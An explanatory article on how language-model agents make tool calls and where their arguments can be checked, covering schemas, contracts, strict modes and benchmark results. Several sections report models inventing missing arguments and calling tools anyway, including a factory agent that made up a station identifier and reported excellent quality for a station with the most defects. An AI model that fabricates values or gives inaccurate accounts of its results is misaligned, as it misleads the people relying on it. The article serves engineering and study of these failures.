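# Do Language Models Check Inputs Before Calling Tools?

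## How a tool call is made and where its inputs can be checked

On its own, a large language model only produces text. Developers connect it to tools so that it can look up an order, edit a file or send a payment. A tool is any function, service or command that the model can have executed. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and gives the values to run it with. These values, such as a file path, a date or an order number, are the call's arguments.

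An ordinary program around the model, not the model itself, runs the tool call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness, and defines an agentic model, or agent, as a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, reads the replies, runs the tools and repeats the process until the task is finished, with no person steering each step. This is why the call's arguments need checking. A wrong number that somebody might notice in a chat reply can, in a tool call, send a payment to a stranger before anybody has read it.

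### From request to action

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked, asks for a refund and gives her email address. The shop's agent has two tools, `find_order(email)` and `refund(order_id, amount)`.

The harness first sends the model the customer's message together with a list of the tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the argument names, types and allowed values. The entry for the refund tool might look like this:

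```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Pay back money for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.01}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model reads tool definitions as text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, says the definitions go into the system message (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) and take up room there like any other text. The model doesn't see the code behind the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, says the model receives only the schema and, later, the results.

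The model now writes a call to `find_order` with the customer's email address as its argument. The call is still only text and hasn't run yet. Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a course text, uses the term "execution boundary" for this point, where the application still has to parse the arguments, validate them and decide whether to run the call.

Suppose it does run. The harness turns the text into data, picks out the function with the matching name and executes it. It then adds the result to the conversation, marked with the identifier of the call it answers, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In this case the result lists two orders: A-1042, a kettle for $40, and A-1077, a toaster for $65. The model reads the list and writes its next call, to `refund`, with these arguments:

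```json
{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40}
```

The harness runs that call too, which sends the money, and adds the confirmation to the conversation. The loop stops when the model replies without calling another tool, in this case with a message to the customer.

The basic loop is the same at Anthropic and OpenAI, and every check on an argument has to happen somewhere in it, but there are variations. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Usually the tool has already run by the time the developer's program receives the response, so the program can't inspect the arguments first. A model can also write a script that calls several tools, and the harness then runs that script as one piece.

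### Five questions about one refund

The call above is correct if the world is still as `find_order` reported it. Small changes make it wrong in quite different ways.

| Question | Arguments that fail | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call parse? | `{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40` | The closing brace is missing |
| Does it fit the schema? (schema check) | `{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": "forty"}` | The amount must be a number |
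| Did each value come from somewhere? (source check) | `{"order_id": "A-1024", "amount": 40}` | No message or result contains A-1024 |
| Is it the right order? | `{"order_id": "A-1077", "amount": 65}` | A-1077 is the toaster |
| Has anybody refunded it already? (state check) | `{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40}` | An employee refunded the kettle a minute ago |

Each faulty call passes all the tests above it. The last one has exactly the same text as the correct call, so the fault can't be found by reading it. The fault is entirely in the shop's records, so a state check has to look at those records just before the call runs.

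A simple search works as a source check only for arguments copied from the conversation, and some arguments are instead worked out by reasoning. A program can search the conversation for "A-1024" and refuse the call when the string is absent. The same search would also refuse a valid $20 refund if the customer had agreed to take half, because the number 20 appears nowhere in the conversation.

### Who is in a position to check

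The model can read and interpret the customer's own words, so deciding whether she means the kettle or the toaster falls to the model or to a human who reads the conversation. The model can also compare the order number with the earlier result and call `find_order` again before paying, but nothing in the loop requires it to do any of this. It never receives the code of `refund`, so it cannot tell whether the tool will reject a second payment unless the description says so.

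The harness has both the conversation and the call before anything runs. It can parse the call, compare the arguments with the schema, look for where an order number came from, or pause the call and ask a person. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which outside servers offer tools to models, recommends that the program on the model's side show the user the inputs before it calls the server and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. But a general-purpose harness, built to work with any tool, has no rule for what "already refunded" means in this shop.

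The tool can use the shop's database to reject an order number that does not exist, an amount larger than the customer paid, or a second refund. But it receives only two values, without the conversation or any record of where the values came from. In the Model Context Protocol, identifiers passed from one call to the next are ordinary strings to the receiving server, so it cannot distinguish a number the model copied from one the model made up. Under the protocol's guidance, a server should verify on every call that the caller has a right to the thing named. In the invented shop, `refund(order_id, amount)` has no argument for the customer, so the tool can check ownership only if the harness passes her login separately. The toaster refund would pass all these checks, because the order exists, is hers, cost $65 and has not been refunded.

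So the information needed for a complete check is scattered, and by default nobody gathers it. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to "validate all tool inputs" but leaves much of what counts as validation open, and it only recommends confirmation by the user. Sample programs do even less. In OpenAI's worked example, a tool that returns a horoscope, the code parses the arguments and passes the star sign straight to the function. The only check is a setting called strict mode, which keeps the call within the schema. That is reasonable for horoscopes, but a developer who copies the pattern for refunds gets no additional protection. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a model. They found code checks both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but checks for all the conditions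 the job required in only 5.3%, largely because programs test the form of a reply more than its meaning.

Developers can prevent the model from getting an argument wrong by having the application's own code supply it. OpenAI advises doing this for values the developer already has. If a customer has picked her order from a menu, for example, the tool should be `submit_refund()` with no parameters, and the code should supply the order number. This doesn't work when a customer only describes a cracked kettle in her own words, because the agent's model then has to work out which order she means.

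### Preconditions and contracts

Programmers had to decide who checks what long before language models existed. A call's precondition is what must be true of the arguments and of the world for the call to do what its caller intends. The classic treatment, *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992), compares a function call to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kg and has no side longer than 2 metres, and must pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier owes nothing and the client is at fault.

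Software contracts work the same way. The caller must make sure that the precondition holds and the function may take it for granted; in return the function guarantees a postcondition, a statement about how things stand afterwards. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction from the company behind the programming language Eiffel, gives the example of adding an entry to a table of limited size. The caller has to see to it that the table has room and that the entry's key is not empty. The function then owes the caller a table with the entry in it, and owes nothing if the caller broke the terms. In Eiffel the programmer writes these conditions into the function itself, under the words "require" and "ensure". In that style, with the conditions in plain English, the refund tool's contract would run roughly as follows:

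```
refund (order_id, amount)
  require
    order_id names an order of this customer
    the customer means this order
    amount is above zero and no more than she paid
    nobody has refunded the order
  ensure
    the customer has received amount
    the order's record shows the refund
```

Of the four requirements, the JSON schema printed earlier expresses half of one, that the amount is above zero.

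Meyer held that a given condition belongs either in the precondition, which the caller must satisfy, or in a test inside the function, but never in both. He was arguing against "defensive programming", the habit of putting in every check one can think of, because redundant checks add code that can go wrong. He also distinguished guaranteeing a condition from testing for it. If one function's postcondition already implies the next one's precondition, a program can call the two in a row with no test in between. On this view, if `find_order` guaranteed that it returned only refundable orders, no further test would be needed before `refund`. Meyer saw no absolute rule for which side should handle which condition, but he noted that the called function often lacks the context to deal with bad values. A general-purpose stack module called to remove an item from an empty stack has no way to determine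 the purpose of the call, and neither does the refund tool in the toaster example.

The vocabulary of contracts still applies when the caller is a language model, and every condition still needs a party responsible for it. The case against double-checking is much weaker, because Meyer's caller was a program with fixed behaviour, written by someone who could read the contract and was answerable for bugs. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, and Weng and colleagues conclude that a condition on what a model returns holds only where the surrounding program tests for it. Writing "the caller guarantees this" in a tool's description is therefore only a request that the model meet the condition.

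The other difficulty is timing, which Meyer raised in a sidebar on parallel computing. A client checks that a queue has room and then inserts an item, but another client may have filled the queue in between. Similarly, the employee refunded the kettle between the agent's check and its call to the refund tool. An earlier check by the model or the harness shortens this gap but does not eliminate it. The tool can eliminate it by checking the record and paying the refund in one indivisible database operation.

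Researchers on language models have taken up the contract idea in several forms. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, attached preconditions to programming problems as one-line assertions such as `assert n > 0`, to keep ill-formed inputs out of their tests of model-written code. *ToolGate* (2026) gives every tool a contract in the notation of Hoare logic, an older formal method for reasoning about programs:

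{P} t {Q}

Here t is the tool, P is a condition on the system's record of trusted facts before t runs, and Q is a condition on that record and on the result t returns. In *Contract2Tool* (2026), a generator produces the contracts from evidence about each tool. For a tool that updates a calendar, the contract may require an event identifier, guarantee an updated event, and carry a high-risk label because the tool changes something outside the conversation. Such a requirement is only that an identifier be present, so the identifier of the wrong meeting would also satisfy it.

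### Clean and silent failure

A call that breaks its precondition fails cleanly if the harness or the tool refuses it, or if it returns an error, so that the agent can correct it. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that is now part of the standard, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future departure dates. The schema can check that the argument is formatted as a date but not that the date is in the future, so the tool's own code has to reject past dates. The sample error in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes the rule that the departure date must be in the future and today's date, which is all the model needs to correct the call.

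However, the error has to reach the model. The standard's earlier wording was ambiguous, and a server could report a bad argument as a protocol error, which the client (the program on the model's side) catches and does not pass on. The proposal describes the result in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When users gave a date without a year, the agent typically filled in 2024, then sent the same request three times without being told why it had failed. The standard now classes such rejections as tool execution errors, which clients should pass to the model.

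A silent failure is a call that runs and does the wrong thing without returning an error. In the toaster refund, for example, the tool pays out $65 and returns a success message, and the model tells the customer that the money for her kettle is on its way. No error prompts the agent to correct the mistake, so somebody finds it later, if at all. A refund is a destructive call, meaning that its effect cannot be undone, so the shop may have to ask the customer to return the money.

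Retrying a failed call can also turn a visible error into an unnoticed one. If a call lacks a required argument, the harness can return an error that names it. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then retry two or three times with the missing information filled in before apologising to the user. This is the right behaviour for a date in the wrong format. But a "missing order_id" error doesn't include the order number. If neither the customer nor a tool has provided one, a model that retries with a made-up number may get the call to go through when it would otherwise have failed.

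## Inventing arguments the user never gave

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle forgets to give her email address. The `find_order` tool requires one, so the agent can either ask her for it or make one up. Making one up is easy, and the invented address will pass a schema check.

Users often leave gaps like this. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real web services. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked a detail the service needed, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17% contained a wrong detail, 15% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11% could refer to more than one thing.

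### Why a model fills the gap

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Wang and colleagues attribute invented arguments to this training. This is plausible because the most likely continuation of a half-written call such as `{"email": "` is an email address. In text of this form, an address nearly always comes next, and a question to the user almost never does.

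Next-token training can't be the whole explanation, because all eight models in the tests began with it and they still behaved very differently when a request lacked a detail. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 asked the right question in 74% of cases, GPT-4o in 52% and o3-mini in none. Something after that first stage must account for much of the difference.

One possible cause is the data that developers use to teach tool use. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that most public datasets contain many tool calls and far fewer cases where a model has tools and is right not to use them. Two popular datasets, APIGen and Hermes, include no requests with missing information, so they train models on complete requests followed by complete calls.

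There is little direct evidence that better data fixes this. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) generated training conversations in which, for example, the assistant asks for the down payment on a car loan before it computes the instalments. When they left out the step that adds such questions, the trained model's score on tasks with missing arguments fell from 22% to 19%. But that step also adds simulated tool errors, and the score on ordinary tasks fell more, from 41% to 35%.

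Benchmarks also favour guessing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) observe in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that most benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asked. Developers who tune a model for such scores have no reason to make it ask about missing requirements.

A plain instruction can change the behaviour a good deal. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to check the request against the tool's requirements and to ask before calling if anything is missing. Questions about the missing detail rose from 52% to 90% of cases for GPT-4o and from zero to 78% for o3-mini. Correct calls rose less for GPT-4o, from 48% to 58%, and from 16% to 54% for o3-mini. (Even without asking anything, o3-mini had guessed its way to the right call 16% of the time.)

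Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found prompting less effective. Prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' main benchmark contains only faulty requests, where a model that always asks does well. On a separate set of 200 clear requests, Wang and colleagues report no loss from the prompt.

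### Removing one detail from the request

For models released between 2022 and 2024, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, measured what happens to the arguments when something goes missing. They began by reading through runs of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use, and sorted its faulty arguments into five kinds:

- **Missing information:** the call leaves out an argument that the task needs.
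- **Redundant information:** the call adds an argument the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
- **Hallucinated name:** the call uses an argument name that the tool doesn't have.
- **Task deviation:** a value departs from the request, for example the wrong region, date or identifier.
- **Specification mismatch:** a value has the wrong type, range or format for the tool.

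Tools tend to reject calls with hallucinated names or missing required arguments, but calls with task deviations usually run without raising an error.

The team then collected 600 starting trajectories (records of an agent working through a request) for each of four models, and used the arguments in them as the reference answers. They altered the inputs in 15 ways, one at a time, which gave 9,000 altered trajectories per model. Six of the alterations affected the tool's documentation:

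- deleting the descriptions of required arguments
- deleting the usage examples
- substituting descriptions from unrelated tools
- stating a wrong data type
- swapping the descriptions of two arguments
- reordering the descriptions

Four of the nine changes altered the user's request. The researchers deleted its first or last detail, replaced values with roundabout phrases, or added distracting information that resembled the real values. The other five altered what earlier tools returned by giving keys meaningless names, adding a prefix to every identifier, changing the naming style in two ways, or breaking the JSON.

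The table's first three numeric columns show the share of cases with a task deviation, and the last shows the share with a specification mismatch.

| Model | First detail deleted | Last detail deleted | Keys in results put in camel case | Wrong type in documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58% | 59% | 19% | 23% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55% | 55% | 1% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 51% | 20% | 24% |
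| Qwen2.5-Plus | 42% | 44% | 7% | 21% |

The camel-case column is a rough baseline, since writing `orderId` for `order_id` removes no information. The two GPT models still deviated in about a fifth of those cases. Deleting a detail raised their rate to between 50 and 60 percent, which is 30 to 40 percentage points above the baseline. Even after this adjustment, deletion is by far the most damaging change to the request.

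Instead of stopping, the models usually filled the gap with invented values. After a deletion, only 3% to 10% of cases showed missing information. By a measure of textual overlap, only 4% to 11% of the faulty values came close to the original. However, Xiong and colleagues tested single-turn conversations, with no user present to answer a question.

Deleting a value from the request did no harm in two situations. Sometimes the request still implied the value, as when a tool needed the code "ja" and the request still contained the words "Japanese language". In other cases, the model first called a tool that could look up the missing value.

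When the documentation gave the wrong data type, the models mostly followed it and produced values the real tool could not use. A model never receives the tool's code, so it has nothing to check the description against.

### What newer models do

Models have become much better at basic tool calls since then. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, finds that frontier models now choose tools and fill in arguments reliably when the request is complete and needs only one call. It finds that they are still weak in long conversations, in tasks that depend on stored state, and in cases where they should hold off on making a call.

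Trinh and colleagues tested the last of these on four frontier models from early 2026. They took 300 coding and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each. A gap was a missing value, an ambiguous instruction or a contradiction. For example, one database task was to count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop is. The agent could call a tool, `ask_human`, which returned the missing information if the agent asked about one of the gaps.

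When given all the information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved between 5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 39% (Claude Opus 4.6). On coding tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

These drops exaggerate how often the models guess, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task and the researchers kept only tasks that are nearly impossible without asking. The share of gaps that a model resolved by asking is more informative. On database tasks, that share was 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 23% for GPT-5.4, 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. On coding tasks, no model exceeded 36%.

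Invented identifiers are particularly dangerous because a search for something that doesn't exist often returns an empty list and no error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data, built on the open model Qwen3-32B. When someone asked about the quality of a bonding station, the model made up the identifier "BOND-1", the database found no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures and excellent quality. The station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls whose arguments could be any text, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

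An agent may fill a required argument with a value it made up entirely or with one copied from the wrong place. *System 1 agents* (2026) counts these two errors separately. As an example of the second, if a customer mentions her sister's email address and the agent searches with it, a program that only checks whether the address appears in the conversation will let the call through.

### Calling, asking or declining

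Instead of making a bad call, a model can ask for more information. If no available tool can do the job, it should decline. Ross and colleagues' benchmark tests this choice between calling, asking and declining. Each item contains a user's question, usually one or more tools, and four ready-made replies: a tool call, a request for more information, a statement that the model can't help, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs live data, a database or some other tool. The benchmark records which reply the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

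To make the items with missing information, the researchers picked a tool with at least two required arguments and had another language model rewrite the question to leave out one of those arguments. The table shows how several models responded. The last three rows show the same 8-billion-parameter model, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, before and after two kinds of training on the benchmark's training set.

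| Model | Detail missing: called anyway | Detail missing: asked | No suitable tool: declined | Call was right: called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 4% | 4% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 64% | 4% | 86% |
| xLAM 7B | 31% | 60% | 13% | 58% |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 69% | 27% | 17% | 97% |
| Minitron 8B, plus correct examples | 27% | 71% | 40% | 88% |
| Minitron 8B, plus preference training | 24% | 64% | 66% | 77% |

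Llama called a tool almost regardless of the question. Size did not help much. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model asked in 60% of cases, and the model ten times larger asked in 64%. On a smaller set of 300 items, models wrote their replies freely and GPT-4-Turbo sorted them into the four types. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 61 out of 100, and GPT-4-Turbo had 65. F1 combines how often a model picks each type of reply when it should with how often its picks are right.

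Preference training shows the model a correct reply and a wrong reply to the same question and adjusts it to favour the correct one. On the 300 judged items, it raised the small model's score from 35 to 66, slightly above GPT-4-Turbo. Most of the gain over training on correct examples alone came from the model declining. Invented calls barely fell further, and the model asked less often than before.

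Preference training also made the model more cautious. On Ross and colleagues' own benchmark, the preference-trained model withheld 23% of the calls it should have made, compared with 12% after training on correct examples and 3% before either. Ross and colleagues present preference training as the method that avoids making a model too reluctant to make calls, and that is true on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of ordinary calls. There the model scored 62% before preference training and 63% after, against 58% with correct examples alone.

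### Values that have to be worked out

A request can also contain everything the tool needs, but in the wrong form. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests in English, French and Spanish, tests 17 models on tasks where the user states a weight in pounds but the tool needs kilograms, or names a place but the tool needs a postal code. It also tests requests with missing or superfluous details. All of these changes lowered accuracy, and missing details lowered it most because the models tended to invent the missing value and call the tool anyway.

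Converting pounds to kilograms takes one multiplication by a fixed number, but converting a town to coordinates requires the model to look them up or recall them accurately. In one of the published examples, the user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon. The sample answer gives coordinates roughly 260 kilometres away. They have the right format and are in the right part of the world, so the search would run and return either nothing or restaurants in another region.

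Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, studied harder cases of this sort with real tools for managing cloud networks. The tool is already chosen, and the model only has to fill in the arguments. One example is a request for a database's performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to copy the database identifier from an earlier result, translate the reported symptoms into three metric names, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day.

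Their benchmark, ParamBench, has 1,022 such items in five grades. A fixed rule assigns the first grade that fits:

| Grade | What the arguments involve | Items |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | No nesting, no links between arguments, nothing from earlier results | 102 |
| L2 | At most one level of nesting and one value from the top level of an earlier result | 198 |
| L3 | Up to two levels of nesting, any number of values from earlier results | 208 |
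| L4 | Up to three levels, with at least one argument that depends on another | 256 |
| L5 | Everything else | 258 |

The grades are rough. The paper lists the Beijing example as L5, although its arguments aren't nested and the rule as printed would place it lower.

The next table shows the percentage of calls with every argument right after the model saw three worked examples. The single-field column gives partial credit. NESTFUL is an outside benchmark where many values come from earlier calls, and xLAM is another with simpler calls.

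| Model | ParamBench | ParamBench, single fields | NESTFUL | xLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5 | 78.5 | 42.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 80.9 | 32.0 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9 | 78.9 | 36.6 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2 | 65.7 | 31.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with the authors' method | 33.1 | 79.8 | 38.8 | 83.2 |

Models fill in most fields correctly, but a call has many fields, and one error makes the whole call wrong. In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of the failed calls violated the schema. The rest were well-formed but contained wrong values.

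### A warning inside the model

The method in the last row relies on a discovery about what happens just before the model writes a value. At that point the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Yu and colleagues trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from this list whether the coming value will be correct:

r = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w and b are weights learned from examples with known answers, and σ converts the result into a probability r. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong value, the probe scored the correct one higher 98.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the model's token probabilities.

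The probe then selects training data, which is useful because user requests are plentiful and expert-checked answers are expensive:

1. Train the model on a small set of requests with checked answers.
2. Train the probe on the same set.
3. Let the model write several candidate calls for each of many unlabelled requests.
4. Average the probe's scores over each call's arguments, and keep the best call for a request only if it passes a threshold, typically 0.9.
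5. Retrain the original model on the checked answers plus the calls that passed.

Training on the checked answers alone raised the average share of fully correct calls from 19.7% to 51.6% across five open models and seven benchmarks. Adding the probe's selection raised it to 59.6%, compared with 53.9% when all the model's own answers were kept unfiltered. The probe can also choose among several candidates when the model is in use, which added 4.6 points on two of the benchmarks. On ParamBench, the two techniques together added 11 points at L3, 5 at L4 and 12 at L5, where the model had previously got nothing right.

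The probe works well only on data similar to its training data. One trained for Qwen3-8B on ParamBench fell to 77% on NESTFUL, where 50% is chance, so each new domain needs its own probe and its own checked answers. The probe also needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't expose. Within those limits, the result matters for guessed arguments because it means a model's hidden states can contain a usable signal that a value is wrong even when the model writes that value. Yu and colleagues use that signal to choose a better candidate. A harness could also stop and ask the user when the score is low, but they did not test that.

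### When a guess is better than a question

Users don't want an agent that asks about everything. Trinh and colleagues note that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Under their scoring, an agent that asks that many questions to resolve four of five gaps gets 14.5 out of 100. Some models do ask unnecessarily. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, records Claude Opus asking for information already in its context, while Gemini 3 Flash picked values without asking.

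A model can fill many gaps from the context, without asking the user or making up a value. If the shop's customer has already logged in, her email address is on record, and asking for it again only annoys her. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives a model credit for asking, for explaining what is missing, and for correctly inferring a value from the context, but fails it for making one up.

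For a real guess, the trade-off is simple to write down. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and q the cost of bothering the user. Guessing is worthwhile when

p × L < q

Someone who asks a phone for today's weather almost certainly means the weather where they are. If not, they see the wrong city's name and correct it in a few seconds, so both p and L are small. When someone sets an alarm without giving a time, seven o'clock is a sensible default for many people, but a wrong guess may make someone miss a flight. With two orders on the customer's account and no hint which one she means, a guess is wrong half the time and may send $65 that the shop can't take back. Asking her a short question is much less trouble than risking that loss.

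Models should almost never guess identifiers, even in a call that only reads data. A model has no typical station number to fall back on, so p is high. L depends on whether anybody notices the error, and the factory's manager had no reason to doubt a report of excellent quality. The agents that most need to ask may also be the worst at estimating p. In one recurring pattern among the failures that Trinh and colleagues analysed, the model was confident in a wrong belief and showed no sign of having detected a gap.

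An agent can lower L by stating its assumption, for example by telling the user that it searched within five kilometres because she gave no distance. She can then correct it, and the guess still takes less of her time than a question would have. With a refund, she would see the message only after the money had gone, so the agent has to ask first.

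## What a schema check catches and what it lets through

Most of the invented values in the previous section had the right type and format, so a schema check would have passed them. The check is still useful because it takes little compute and removes some errors completely. The errors it removes depend on which rules the software enforces, and on whether it enforces them while the model is writing the call or afterwards.

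### A schema for a file tool

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent that tidies its clients' files, and one of its tools deletes old files from a client's folder. In the format that Anthropic uses, the tool's definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "description": "Delete a client's old files from one folder.",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
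    "properties": {
      "client_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$"},
      "folder": {"type": "string"},
      "before": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "permanent": {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["client_id", "folder", "before", "permanent"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The part under `input_schema` is in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data. `required` lists the arguments a call must contain, and `additionalProperties: false` disallows any others. The `pattern` requires the letter C, a hyphen and four digits, and the `format` requires a date written as year, month and day. The last argument determines whether the files go to a recycle bin or are permanently deleted.

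An accountant asks the agent to bin Lind Bakery's drafts from before 2025. The correct call has these arguments:

```json
{"client_id": "C-2041", "folder": "drafts",
 "before": "2025-01-01", "permanent": false}
```

The table shows what a schema check does with seven faulty versions.

| Fault in the call | Schema check | Result if the call ran |
|---|---|---|
| No `before` | Fails | The tool has no cut-off date |
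| `"permanent": "no"` | Fails | Depends on how the tool reads the text |
| An extra argument, `"year": 2024` | Fails | The tool ignores it or crashes |
| `"client_id": "Lind"` | Fails | The tool finds no such client |
| `"client_id": "C-2014"` | Passes | Another client loses its drafts |
| `"folder": "invoices"` | Passes | The bakery loses its invoices |
| `"before": "2026-01-01"` | Passes | A further year of drafts goes |

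The first four would mostly have caused a visible error anyway. The last three are silent failures, and the schema does nothing about them.

A tighter schema helps a little. If the harness knows which clients the accountant works for, it can replace the pattern with an `enum`, a list of permitted values, so the model can no longer invent a client. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* recommends an enum wherever an argument has a limited set of values. But C-2014 may also be her client, in which case the list contains both numbers. A rule about dates has the same weakness, since both cut-off dates are real and an accountant could want either.

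### Enforcing the schema while the model writes

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. In constrained decoding, the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before each pick, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and rules out the rest:

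p′(t) = p(t) / S if token t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for the token, and S is the sum of the probabilities of all allowed tokens, so that the new values add up to 1.

Suppose the model has written `"permanent": ` and gives a probability of 50% to a quotation mark (the start of "no"), 40% to `false` and 10% to `true`. The schema rules out the quotation mark, so S is 0.5 and the other two probabilities rise to 80% and 20%. The call will now contain a valid boolean, but `false` is still four times as likely as `true`, because the constraint corrects the form of the answer without adding information about which answer is right.

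This matters when the model lacks a value. Before starting the call, it can ask the accountant for the client number. Once it has written `"client_id": "C-`, it can only continue with four digits and can't write that it doesn't know the number. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and may therefore hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, which works only if the schema allows them, for example by accepting `null` as well as text.

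### What the strict modes guarantee

In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced output that matches a developer's schema. Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025) and a general release in February 2026. Both companies call the setting strict mode, but they support different parts of JSON Schema. The limits below come from OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

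| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Optional arguments | Up to 24 across all strict tools | None; `null` stands in for a missing value |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | No | Yes, except on fine-tuned models |
| Schemas that contain themselves | No | Yes |
| Size limits | 20 strict tools per request, 16 arguments with alternative types | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values |

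Anthropic's strict mode doesn't support number ranges, so it would reject the shop's refund schema, which sets a minimum amount of 0.01, with an error. The sample flight-search schema in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* instead lists each permitted number of passengers, from 1 to 10, but that doesn't work for amounts of money. Anthropic's helper libraries can move an unsupported rule into the argument's description, where the model can read it but isn't forced to follow it. Some of the helpers then check the finished output against the original rule, but the TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas doesn't.

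Anthropic also advises developers to cut down on optional arguments, since each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. It suggests making the argument required and having the model write the default value itself. This is harmless for the number of search results, but a model that can't omit a client number is more likely to guess one.

A developer may not have strict mode on. Anthropic applies it only to tools marked `strict: true`. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, also leaves it off unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, tries to convert the schema to a strict form and, if it can't, falls back to "best effort" without raising an error. The only sign is a `strict: false` field in the response. Setting strict mode explicitly is safer, because OpenAI then rejects an unsuitable schema and names the problem.

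Google's function-calling guide guarantees less. It tells developers to check why the model stopped, in case it failed to produce a valid call. In one of its examples, a tool for dimming lights takes brightness as a whole number, but the limit of 0 to 100 appears only in the description. A brightness of 500 therefore fits the schema, and the sample function accepts it.

Even with strict mode on, some output doesn't match the schema. Anthropic lists safety refusals, replies cut off by the length limit, and differences in capitalization. If a schema allows the folder name "Tax returns", the model may produce "Tax Returns" without triggering an error. On a case-sensitive file system, a tool that creates missing folders would make a second folder next to the first. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values.

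Anthropic nevertheless promises "No need to validate and retry tool calls" on its page about strict tools. In its example, a booking system needs a number of passengers, and Claude might write "two" or "2" without strict mode but will always write 2 with it. The promise is fair for types, apart from those exceptions, but the developer still has to check that the number of passengers is correct.

### Checking the finished call

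The alternative is a validator, a program that checks the finished call and returns an error if something is wrong. A retry takes time, but the error can reveal a problem that constrained decoding would have hidden. If a model writes "unknown" as the client number, the harness can see that the number is missing and tell the model to ask the user for it. Strict mode would have forced the model to write four digits.

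Developers can use both. Google's *Structured output* passes the finished text of its examples through a validation library, although the service has already applied the same schema. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends several layers:

1. Strict mode keeps malformed arguments from appearing.
2. Code in front of the tool checks types, ranges and lengths again, as well as relations between arguments and facts in outside systems.
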